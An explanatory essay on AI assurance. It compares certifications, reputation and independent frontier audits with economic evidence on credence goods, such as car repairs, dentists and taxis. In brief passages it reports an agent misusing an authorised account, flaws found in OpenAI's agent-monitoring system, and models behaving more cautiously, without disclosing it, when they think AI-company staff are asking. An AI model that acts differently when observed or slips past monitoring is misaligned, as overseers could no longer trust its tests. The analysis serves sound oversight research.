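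The ticks also apply to particular products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products, including its developer platform and ChatGPT Enterprise, but not the ordinary ChatGPT that most people use. OpenAI's ISO 42001 certification also covers consumer products and the models themselves. Anthropic's list covers its commercial products. Google's ISO 42001 certification covers Google Cloud, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, through which people use Google DeepMind's models.

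Coverage can change during a conversation. Aptible, a company that sells hosting for health software, reports that Anthropic's HIPAA agreement excludes the features that let Claude carry out tasks on its own, even when a user reaches them from a covered chat. A nurse could start using an excluded feature without noticing.

### What the certificates leave out

Brundage and colleagues say an audit of an AI developer should cover four kinds of risk. The first is deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack. The second is unintended behaviour, which includes a model making harmful mistakes or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend (*misaligned behaviour*). The other two are information security failures and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also have auditors look at *internal deployment*, a company's own use of its models.

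The developers' certificates deal mainly with information security, and mainly with the part of it that customers worry about.

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Customer data, and who can get access to the systems that hold it | Dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour; internal deployment, unless the company puts those systems in scope |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The process for managing information security in the certified services | Dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour; internal deployment outside those services |
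| ISO 42001 certificate | The process for managing AI, such as policies, assigned roles and risk assessments | Any limit on what a model may be able to do, or any safety test that it must pass; internal deployment outside the certified scope |
| HIPAA agreement | The vendor's duties when it handles health data in covered products | Whether the model's medical answers are right, and every risk unrelated to health data |

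A developer could encrypt its customers' data, review every change to its code, close departing employees' accounts the same day, and still release a model that can guide an amateur through an attack on a water company. An accountant could properly give the developer a clean opinion because all its SOC 2 controls worked. A developer could also give an AI agent an approved account on its internal network, and the agent could use it to copy files for a purpose nobody intended. A test of access controls would show that the account was authorised.

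OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report also leaves out processing integrity, which covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid and accurate. Of the five SOC 2 categories, this is the closest to a test of whether the product does its job. But including it would not have shown whether ChatGPT's answers are true, because the criteria were written for systems such as payroll software, where everyone agrees on what a correct result is.

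Security work still matters to AI safety because someone who steals a model's weights can strip out its safeguards. Strict control over who can access the weights is one of the main defences against this. But a SOC 2 report is evidence about the weights' security only if it covers the systems where the company stores them. The published lists of products are not enough to establish this, so a buyer would have to read the report.

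ISO 42001 looks like the exception, because it is about AI. Anthropic (2025) described its certificate, issued by the certification body Schellman, as independent validation of a framework to "identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". It has also listed outside certifications among its safety measures, alongside testing models before release. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* is more restrained, and acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company can have a thorough process for assessing risks and still decide to accept a very large one.

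Certifiers can be blunter than their clients about the limits of a certificate. EY CertifyPoint (2026) warns on its certificate for Google Cloud's quality management that readers should not take it as "any form of assurance" about how well the company performs. It used the same words on an earlier Google certificate for information security. The disclaimer is partly a legal precaution, but it also fairly describes the limits of what inspecting a management system can establish.

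### Could an attestation cover AI safety?

People who favour attestation can accept all these gaps and blame the criteria. Accountants examine data security because the AICPA's criteria cover it, and someone could write different criteria. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, argues roughly that the framework exists and needs the right criteria. The firm distinguishes these from ISO 42001, which was designed to assess whether a company has a governance process in place.

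There is a modest precedent for adding specialized controls to a standard attestation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023) is an example report in which the accountant also examines a company against the alliance's own list of cloud security controls. An AI developer could add a control such as "no model goes into use, inside the company or outside it, until the safety team has completed the tests in our policy and signed the results". The accountant would check a sample of models, or all of them if there were only ten, for the test records, dates and signatures.

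An accountant examining the records could see how long the safety team had for its tests, and an executive who wanted to shorten that time would know that the accountant would see the dates. The examination would also catch a company that had quietly stopped following its own policy.

The harder problem arises when a company faithfully follows a policy whose tests are too easy. Schoenfeld cautions against assuming that auditors have more technical expertise than management, since their expertise lies in evaluating controls. Accounting firms can hire specialists, as they already do for cloud security, but cloud security specialists work with controls whose purpose is well understood, such as a firewall or a second login step. For a new model, the developer's own researchers may disagree about which tests would reveal a dangerous ability, and an auditor's signature on the results cannot show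 which researchers are right.

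## The case for checking the practices themselves

An outsider who suspects that a developer's tests are too easy could run harder ones, but only if the developer allows it. Brundage and colleagues want such access to become routine. They propose *frontier AI auditing*, in which independent experts with deep, secure access to a company's private information verify its claims about safety and security and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

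They argue that outsiders now have to take every company at its word or rely on a mix of unreliable signals, including how trustworthy its leaders seem. Publishing more would not be enough, because many important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want experts to examine those details privately and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do.

Some of the people behind the proposal have an interest in it. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes these audits, though he writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it does not mainly aim to carry them out itself. Some co-authors work for METR, a nonprofit that already reviews developers' safety reports. Others work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI and, according to The Decoder, helps fund AVERI.

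### What an auditor would examine

Even if an auditor tests the hospital's model thoroughly and finds that it behaves well, the developer could still be running a serious risk elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues call it an *abstraction error* to judge a whole company by one part of it, and describe several ways to make this error.

A developer runs many models, including previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and research models with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may have examined only the safest one. A model can also become riskier as soon as the developer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Safeguards that work individually may fail in combination, for example when a criminal splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces and spreads them across several accounts. A developer may also secure its public product well but leave its stored weights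 exposed. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

Auditors would therefore examine the company as a whole. They would look at its models, including unfinished ones, and at the filters and login controls around them. They would also check its computing hardware and how it has been used. If a developer can account for only 90% of its chips' working time, the rest could reflect poor records or an undisclosed model. Auditors would review governance too, including who approves a release, how the company handles incidents, and whether staff describe a habit of cutting corners. They would check information security in all of these areas, because a thief could get in through the software, the data centre or a careless employee.

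The checks also cover internal deployment, because an audit of only released products would miss a powerful model that the company keeps for its own use.

### The four assurance levels

Audits can vary enormously in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to show how much the auditors take on trust. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels assume that heavy investment begins soon.

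| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid 2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

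In an AAL-1 audit, a small team tests one system, mostly by sending it requests and studying the answers. The team can switch off some safety filters, read a limited number of internal documents and interview key staff. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. It assumes without checking that staff do what the paperwork describes, that the company has disclosed every relevant system, and that the model has no abilities that only more skilled testing would reveal.

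Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They considered METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) one of the first examples. Anthropic had argued that two of its models posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR assessed that argument with access to an unredacted draft.

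AAL-2 auditors spend months at the company and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see part of the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, past incidents and records of decisions, and they interview people in several departments. They also rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they test is the one customers get. These checks can expose sloppiness, selective reporting of favorable results and policies that staff ignore. For example, auditors could use logs and interviews, rather than only management's account, to learn whether the safety team had two days or two months for its tests. They still assume that the parts they examine resemble the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. The proposal sets AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

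At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system, process or decision, and they stay for years. They have full access to the models and watch major training runs and releases as they happen. They also track the company's computing power closely enough to rule out a large secret training run. With this much access, most attempts at concealment should fail. Outsiders must still trust that the monitoring equipment works, that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues thought this level was very difficult to achieve when they wrote, and accepted that a deeply suspicious party would still not rely on it when the stakes were very high.

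AAL-4 is for parties who expect each other to cheat, such as the United States and China checking compliance with an agreement on AI safety. Several independent teams would make surprise inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and reward whistleblowers. Computers would keep logs that nobody could alter unnoticed. The parties would still have to trust that no one had invented an entirely new way to evade the checks, and that well-studied encryption had no undiscovered flaw. This level was not feasible in January 2026.

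### Testing a claim about stolen weights

Consider a developer that claims nobody can steal its model weights. It keeps them at two guarded sites. Its policy allows 40 people to reach them, always with a colleague's approval. But a research team once made a third copy for a project with a partner and forgot about it, and a single password protects that copy. (The case is invented.)

An outsider can infer from the founders' reputation for taking security seriously that the founders would want to know about the third copy, but not that the copy exists.

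A SOC 2 report may cover only the systems that serve customers. If it does cover one of the guarded sites, the accountant might sample 25 access requests, find that a colleague approved each one, and properly give a clean opinion. Brundage and colleagues note that ordinary security audits are mature and widely used, while outside assessment of how well developers protect model weights is far less mature.

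An AAL-1 auditor reads the policy and gets a written statement that 40 people have access. The auditor would notice if one site's written procedure contradicted the policy, but has little way to check what happens in practice. A SOC 2 examination that covered the right systems could therefore be better evidence for this claim than an AAL-1 audit, since the accountant at least inspects samples. The assurance levels were designed for judging AI risks generally, and ranking higher on one scale does not guarantee better evidence on every point.

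An AAL-2 audit has a reasonable chance of finding the forgotten copy. A researcher may mention it in an interview, or it may appear in an old incident record. The lead auditor can also hire *penetration testers*, security experts who try to break in as a real attacker would. If they get the weights, the claim is false, whatever the company's reputation. Failure would show only that attackers with their skill couldn't get the weights in the time they had. A foreign intelligence service might do better, and the auditors may never have looked at the system that holds the forgotten copy.

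### Audits since the proposal

METR has carried out much of the published work since January 2026, and the results give some idea of what access can reveal. METR (2026) read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. In a second review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff that asked coarse questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone, but other evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it.

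A deeper review followed in the autumn, when METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The review's length and access were closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, but it examined the pace of research, not the company's safety practices as a whole.

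The access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the confidential version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate only slightly under two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was not false, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low and thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

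OpenAI has also given outside testers access. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company.

Both companies already had SOC 2 reports and well-known safety commitments, but neither the reports nor the commitments would have led an outsider to these findings. However, this evidence comes from two companies that chose to admit testers, and nobody has yet shown that audited developers cause less harm than unaudited ones.

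### Objections and replies

Developers worry about revealing secrets. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive files with financial auditors and potential buyers. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises and computers, and the developer could divide the most sensitive material among several auditors. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets each side run tests without exposing its secrets to the other, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

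These arrangements protect the developer but do not help the public see the evidence. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and identify which ones depended on redacted evidence. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, still expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter.

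A reader of a redacted audit trusts the auditor instead of the developer, which helps only if the auditor is independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its access also depends on Anthropic's goodwill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the evaluators now work in Anthropic's offices, and Edwards calls such an arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics have attacked some of the evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. So people judge auditors by their pedigree, as they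 do developers. The proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and research into who should pay for audits.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost about as much as Schoenfeld's estimate for a large company's SOC audits. Anthropic would take in that much in about eight minutes at the third-quarter revenue Mowshowitz gives. Delay could cost far more than the fee, judging by the earlier figure of $560 million for a month of testing, but auditors who work alongside the developers during training could avoid much of it. A small start-up might not be able to afford even the fee, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might give up on launching a product.

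It will be harder to find enough auditors. The proposal estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. METR's autumn assessment took about half a person-year to answer essentially one question about one company. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs experts to match every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues would have a lead auditor hire specialists for each subject, and would train and accredit academics. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But if the field grows quickly, it could fill the gap with people who are not good enough.

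Audits can also become box-ticking. Once a company knows which measurements count, it has a reason to improve those and neglect the rest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests, look for unexpected failures and change their methods as AI changes. This is in tension with Kreps's argument that people can catch a lax auditor more easily when every audit follows the same fixed procedure. The proposal tries to meet both aims by letting auditors choose their methods within a standard process. Auditors would record their work in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB would inspect them. Repeating the work would expose a lax auditor, but it would also take up the time of experts who are already scarce.

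Audits also go out of date because models change. Suppose that important changes arrive at random, on average once a month. The chance that an audit still describes the system is then 37% after one month and 5% after three, so a yearly certificate would be out of date for most of the year. The proposed remedy is to check each thing as often as it changes. Auditors might review governance once or twice a year and examine each major release when it happens, while software monitors the public product continuously. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer held. But nobody has agreed how large a change must be to require another review.

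The most difficult objection is that there is no accepted measure of safety to audit against. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread doubts about the state of the science. Existing laws mostly require a developer to have a safety policy, without specifying how strict it must be. Many developers' claims are also too vague to verify.

Auditors can still verify a good deal without such a measure. They do not need a definition of safety to find that a company skipped a test it promised to run, or that 400 people can access model weights that only 40 should. It is harder to judge whether a model is safe enough, because the worst behaviour that testers find shows only that the model is at least that bad. Testing may also change how the model behaves. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the models believed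 was asking, and found that the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this. An audit report that certified a model as safe would therefore go beyond the evidence, even if the auditors had seen everything.

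### Where the positions disagree about facts

People who trust reputation, people who accept certificates and people who want direct checks could all agree that stronger evidence is preferable. They disagree about the value of evidence that is easier to get, such as a reputation or a certificate, and much of that disagreement depends on questions that someone can investigate.

The case for checking depends partly on whether reputation keeps sellers honest when buyers cannot judge what they bought. Klein and Leffler's argument for reputation works if cheating eventually comes to light. If sellers in controlled experiments cheat about as often when customers can see their past record as when they can't, a developer's good reputation is a poor reason to skip the checks.

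Another question is whether pedigree and certificates predict outcomes. AI has too few recorded disasters to settle this, but hospitals and data security have long records of both credentials and harm. If patients of accredited hospitals die less often than similar patients elsewhere, or if companies with security certificates suffer fewer breaches than similar companies without them, then comparable credentials might deserve some weight in AI. A regulator would also need to know whether the credential caused the difference.

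Advocates of certificates and audits both need a way to keep examiners honest. If examiners tend to go easy on companies they depend on for fees or access, a deep audit could fail for the same reason as a shallow one. Evidence that particular rules make examiners more truthful would help both groups.

The last dispute is whether the developers with the best reputations for safety have kept inconvenient commitments more often than other developers. If so, reputation has carried real information, but not if all developers have dropped such commitments at about the same rate.

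## Does reputation keep sellers honest when buyers cannot judge quality?

Klein and Leffler's idea that future profits act as a bond works only if customers eventually learn about bad work. Economists have used theory, laboratory experiments and undercover visits to businesses to study markets where customers often never find out.

### When prices alone remove the motive to cheat

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) gives the example of a leaking car radiator, which may need only a new gasket or may need replacing. A mechanic can undertreat by fitting a gasket when the car needs a new radiator, overtreat by replacing the radiator when a gasket would have worked, or overcharge by fitting a gasket and billing for a radiator.

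Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) found conditions under which prices alone remove the motive for undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging. Customers must be alike in how likely they are to need the expensive repair and in how much they value a working car. They must commit to accepting the recommended repair, and the mechanic must stick to prices posted in advance. The market also needs either *liability* or *verifiability*. Liability means that the mechanic must provide a repair sufficient for the customer's need, which rules out undertreatment. Verifiability means that the customer can confirm which repair the mechanic performed, which rules out overcharging.

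Suppose half of all leaking cars need a gasket, which costs the mechanic $200 to fit, and half need a radiator, which costs $600. A working car is worth $1,000 to its owner. A liable mechanic can charge $800 for either repair. The mechanic then can't overcharge, because both repairs have the same price, and fitting a needless radiator would only add $400 to the mechanic's costs. If the mechanic isn't liable but owners can see which part they got, the mechanic can charge $600 for a gasket and $1,000 for a radiator. Either repair earns $400, so the mechanic gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. Customers who understand this will distrust a mechanic who makes more on one repair than the other, so mechanics have a reason to keep their margins equal.

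With neither protection, a selfish mechanic fits a gasket every time and bills for a radiator. The repair works half the time, so it is worth $500 to the owner on average. If the owner and the mechanic could each make $160 elsewhere, the owner would pay at most $340, which would leave the mechanic only $140 after the cost of the gasket. No price is acceptable to both, so the market collapses.

These conditions are hard to meet. For example, if customers can leave after hearing the diagnosis, verifiability may no longer be enough. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe later models in which the mechanic sometimes does best by giving every customer the same repair, whatever the car needs.

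### The 2011 experiment

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the theory on 936 undergraduates, who traded for real money in groups of four buyers and four sellers. The costs and values had the same proportions as in the radiator example. In each of 16 rounds, each seller posted a price for a cheap treatment and a price for a costly one. Buyers were equally likely to need either treatment, and decided whether to trade without knowing which. The seller then learned which treatment the buyer needed, chose which to provide and charged one of the two prices. Buyers could tell from their earnings whether the treatment had worked, but if it had, they could not tell whether a cheaper one would have worked too.

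The researchers switched four features on or off, which made 16 versions of the market. Under liability, the software did not let sellers undertreat. Under verifiability, sellers had to charge the price of the treatment they had provided. With reputation, buyers could recognise each seller and look up their own past dealings with that seller, but not other buyers' dealings. With competition, buyers chose a seller after comparing all four sellers' prices, instead of being assigned one at random.

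In the table, "gains" means the share of possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved. "Undertreatment" is the share of buyers needing the costly treatment who traded and got the cheap one.

| Measure | Rules in force | No reputation or competition | Reputation | Competition | Reputation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | None | 45% | 63% | 73% | 85% |
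| | Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 88% | 93% |
| | Liability | 82% | 76% | 99% | 98% |
| | Liability and verifiability | 82% | 76% | 98% | 99% |
| Gains | None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| | Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| | Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| | Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |
| Undertreatment | None | 53% | 56% | 73% | 64% |
| | Verifiability | 60% | 38% | 53% | 36% |

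Liability made by far the largest difference. It raised the gains from 18% to 84% in the basic market, and the average buyer's earnings from 1.00 to 2.12 points a round. A buyer who refused to trade got 1.6 points, so without liability the average buyer would have earned more by staying out of the market. Buyers paid for the protection through a higher average price, which rose from 7.08 to 7.77 points.

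Part of this result was built in because the software made undertreatment impossible, so the experiment gives no evidence about how well courts prevent it. The results are more informative about overtreatment and overcharging, which sellers could still choose. Sellers rarely overtreated. They overcharged in 75% of the cases where they could, but this cost buyers little because the two posted prices were usually close together.

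Competition lowered prices and attracted more buyers, but did not make sellers more honest overall.

Reputation did little to keep sellers honest. When sellers faced neither liability nor verifiability, it brought more buyers into the market and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed about the same. Sellers' average earnings rose from 2.69 to 3.21 points, while buyers' fell from 1.00 to 0.75, though the fall was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that buyers may have become too trusting because they could recognise sellers.

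One likely reason for the weak effect is that buyers had few chances to catch a seller cheating. With random pairing, a buyer met each seller about four times in 16 rounds and needed the costly treatment in about two of those meetings. In the other two, the cheap treatment was enough, so the buyer couldn't learn whether the seller would provide it even when the costly one was needed. Huck, Lünser and Tyran found that reputation had a much larger effect in a similar laboratory market where buyers always discovered poor quality.

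The experiment may also understate what reputation can do for a real company, because everyone knew that the market would close after round 16. A company that expects to stay in business has more reason to protect its reputation. In the last round, a selfish seller has no reason to be honest, and since buyers know this, honesty in round 15 earns no reward either. The same reasoning applies back to round 1, so under standard theory reputation should have had no effect.

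A company's reputation also usually draws on more than one customer's experience. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, ran a similar experiment in which some buyers could see how sellers had treated everyone. This information did not significantly reduce undertreatment, and it increased overcharging when sellers competed on price. Sellers who had undertreated people in earlier rounds cut their prices, and many buyers came back to them. Undertreatment was significantly lower when the researchers fixed prices, because sellers had a decent margin to protect and could not use discounts to make up for bad work. This fits Klein and Leffler's argument that honesty depends on a seller's profit margin.

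Some sellers did not need any of these incentives. In the basic market of the 2011 experiment, with no rules and no reputation to protect, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment every time. A similar share always gave the cheap one. People who trust pedigree are therefore right that some sellers take care when nobody is watching, but it is hard to tell which sellers do.

### Why the failure of verifiability does not count against verification

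Verifiability alone had no significant effect on trade, gains or undertreatment, although theory predicted that it would work as well as liability. This was partly because only about 4% of the prices sellers posted gave them the same profit on both treatments. They most often posted prices of 6 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the costly one. These prices would split the gains evenly if the seller were honest, but they leave a profit of 4 points on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the costly one, so sellers had a reason to undertreat.

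Equal margins did not always make sellers honest either. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earned 2 points from either treatment, but a buyer who needed only the cheaper one kept 6 points if the seller was honest and 2 if the seller overtreated. Sellers overtreated in 38% of these cases. The researchers think some sellers disliked earning less than the buyer.

These results don't necessarily count against checking AI developers' practices, because verifiability in the experiment meant only that buyers could confirm which treatment they received, not whether it was the right one. For example, a mechanic who leaves the old radiator in the car's boot has proved that the owner got a new one, but not that the car needed it. Similarly, a customer might be able to confirm that a developer spent two months testing a model without knowing whether two months was enough. Nobody in the experiment could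 independently diagnose a buyer's problem and compare it with the treatment, which is roughly what a skilled auditor with inside access tries to do.

The experiment gives a reason to doubt audits that only inspect records. An accountant who confirms that the safety team ran every test in the company's policy provides something close to verifiability, but the tests may still be too easy.

Independent diagnosis also solves only part of the problem. In a 2017 laboratory experiment by Greiner and colleagues, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer summarise, one participant diagnosed the patient and another provided the treatment. Overtreatment fell by 26%, but undertreatment rose by 19%, and the overall gain was too small to be reliable. An auditor who works out which safeguards a model needs would therefore also have to check that the developer puts them in place.

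Some evidence suggests that reputation works better when buyers can check something. In the 2011 experiment, adding reputation to verifiability reduced undertreatment from 60% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adding competition as well brought undertreatment to 36%, a statistically significant drop from 60%. Without verifiability, undertreatment was 64% even with both reputation and competition. These results are consistent with Kim's model, in which an expert's credibility depends on the customer's ability to check the advice.

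### Undercover customers

Students trading for a few euros may behave differently from professionals with a business to protect, so researchers have also sent undercover customers to real sellers. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one patient, with the same X-ray each time, to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists. He had slight enamel decay in one tooth, which Swiss guidelines and four reference dentists agreed should not be filled. Fifty of the dentists (28%) recommended treatment anyway, at an average estimated cost of 535 Swiss francs. Each proposed one to six fillings, and together they proposed filling at least 13 different teeth.

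That much disagreement suggests that some of the dentists were mistaken rather than dishonest. But money probably played a part, because less busy dentists recommended more needless treatment. Each extra day the patient had to wait for an appointment lowered the chance of a needless recommendation by more than a percentage point. In some visits, the patient mentioned that he had sent his X-ray to a website for another opinion, but this did not significantly improve the advice.

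One visible sign did predict better advice. Swiss dentists must display their price level, but 60% of the practices did not. Those that displayed it were significantly less likely to recommend needless treatment. Perhaps dentists who follow one rule tend to follow others. If so, the price notice helps a patient choose a dentist, but forcing every dentist to display one would not improve their advice.

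Taxi drivers and repair shops cheat too, and they cheat more when someone else is paying. In taxi experiments that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, about 45% of drivers took at least a short detour and 11% overcharged. In Athens, overcharging rose from 20% to 37% of rides when the passenger said an employer would pay. In Austria, computer repair shops charged about 70 euros on average, and over 80% more when they heard an insurer would pay. The shops explained that insured customers worry less about the bill.

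### Does reputation help outside the laboratory?

In a 2012 study described by Mimra and colleagues, Henry Schneider tested the effect of reputation on car repair by taking a car with planted defects to garages. On some visits he gave a nearby address and said he wanted a regular mechanic, while on others he said he was about to move away, so the garage had no future business to lose. Insufficient and unnecessary repairs were both widespread, and he found no evidence that the prospect of repeat business reduced either. Rasch and Waibel did find some signs that repeat business matters. German garages close to highways, which probably see fewer repeat customers, overcharged more, but they may also differ from other garages in other ways.

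Online ratings give a seller more to lose than one customer's repeat business. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) tested whether better-rated computer repair shops charge less for the same work. They loosened the memory modules in working laptops, a fault that a technician can see at once and fix by pushing the modules back in. They took the laptops to 58 shops in Berlin, and every shop fixed the problem. Shops with above-median ratings charged 43.48 euros on average, compared with 59.52 euros at shops with below-median ratings.

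Customers mostly based their ratings on whether the staff were friendly and the repair worked. They could hardly have known whether the price was fair, yet the ratings still predicted it. In an earlier round with 117 shops in other German cities, badly rated shops also took the most advantage of customers who wrongly suspected a more expensive fault. Reputation can therefore predict things that customers cannot judge, at least when sellers who visibly treat customers well also tend to be honest where customers cannot check.

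However, only some of the reviews were useful. Yelp's software sets aside reviews that look unreliable, and in Berlin it set aside more than three-quarters of the total. Shops with more positive reviews among those set aside charged higher prices. A customer who counted every five-star review could have ended up at a worse shop.

The Berlin study shows that ratings can predict honesty, but not that they cause it, since honest shops may simply earn better ratings. *Disentangling Reputation from Selection Effects in Markets with Informational Asymmetries* (Alysandratos, Georganas and Sutter, 2024) used 476 taxi rides in Athens to separate the two explanations. Four research assistants set off at the same time from the same place to the same destination, each in a different kind of taxi, and told their drivers that they had never been there. Some drivers of ordinary yellow cabs also worked through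 an app called Beat, which removed drivers whose ratings fell below 4.5 out of 5. Passengers could rate these drivers after booking through the app, but not after hailing them on the street.

| Kind of taxi | Could the passenger rate the driver? | Average service score (out of 5) | Average fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yellow cab | No | 3.16 | €11.09 |
| Beat driver hailed on the street | No | 3.25 | €11.00 |
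| Beat driver booked through the app | Yes | 3.65 | €10.72 |
| Uber | Yes | 3.94 | €9.92 |

Beat drivers gave better service when the passenger had booked through the app. When nobody could rate them, they did not do significantly better than ordinary cab drivers, though they should have if the app attracted better drivers. The ratings therefore seem to have changed how drivers behaved. Uber's fares are less informative because the company sets them, not the driver.

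The ratings mainly improved things that passengers could see, such as whether the driver smoked, used a phone or ran a red light. The evidence was weak for fares, which depend partly on hidden detours. After adjusting for the route and other factors, Beat drivers charged slightly less when booked through the app than when hailed on the street, but the difference was only marginally significant. Beat drivers had good enough ratings to stay on the app, but their unrated rides were not noticeably better, so passengers hailing a taxi on the street could learn almost nothing from a Beat sticker on the car.

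Reputation can even reward the wrong behaviour when the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, studied vehicle emissions inspections in California. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. A firm could therefore win customers by being lenient, even though the extra pollution would harm other people.

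### What carries over to AI

Undertreatment is the main worry with AI developers, but it is the form of cheating with the least field evidence. Gottschalk and colleagues could not ethically test it because that would have meant leaving a patient without necessary care. The closest field evidence is Schneider's study of garages, and the prospect of repeat business did not help in that study.

In some ways, AI is a harder case than any of these markets. In the laboratory, student buyers found out within the same round if their treatment had failed, yet reputation did not reduce undertreatment unless buyers also had verifiability. An AI company's customers may never learn that it skipped a test. The theory also assumes that the seller can diagnose the problem perfectly and for free, but an AI developer may not know how dangerous its own model is, and can save money by investigating less thoroughly.

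The taxi results suggest that reputation will improve the parts of an AI product that customers notice. If a model insults people or invents court cases, users will complain within hours, so its developer has a strong reason to fix it. Reputation will probably do less for things customers can't see, such as the security of the model's weights. Some customers might even prefer a developer with weaker safeguards because its model refuses fewer requests, much as drivers who want to pass an emissions test might prefer a lenient inspector.

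Reputation may do more to keep AI developers honest than taxi drivers. The largest AI companies have far more to lose, and they have insiders who could expose cheating, which none of these experiments included. The results from the Berlin repair shops also suggest that a good reputation can reveal something about hidden conduct. A buyer could reasonably use reputation to choose between two otherwise similar developers, but the evidence is too weak to justify skipping checks on severe risks.

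### The limits of liability

Liability worked well in the laboratory. Making AI developers pay for the harm they cause, instead of auditing them, could also work when the harm is ordinary. For example, if a model leaves an allergy out of a patient's notes and the patient is injured, the hospital has a record of what the model wrote, and the developer can afford the damages.

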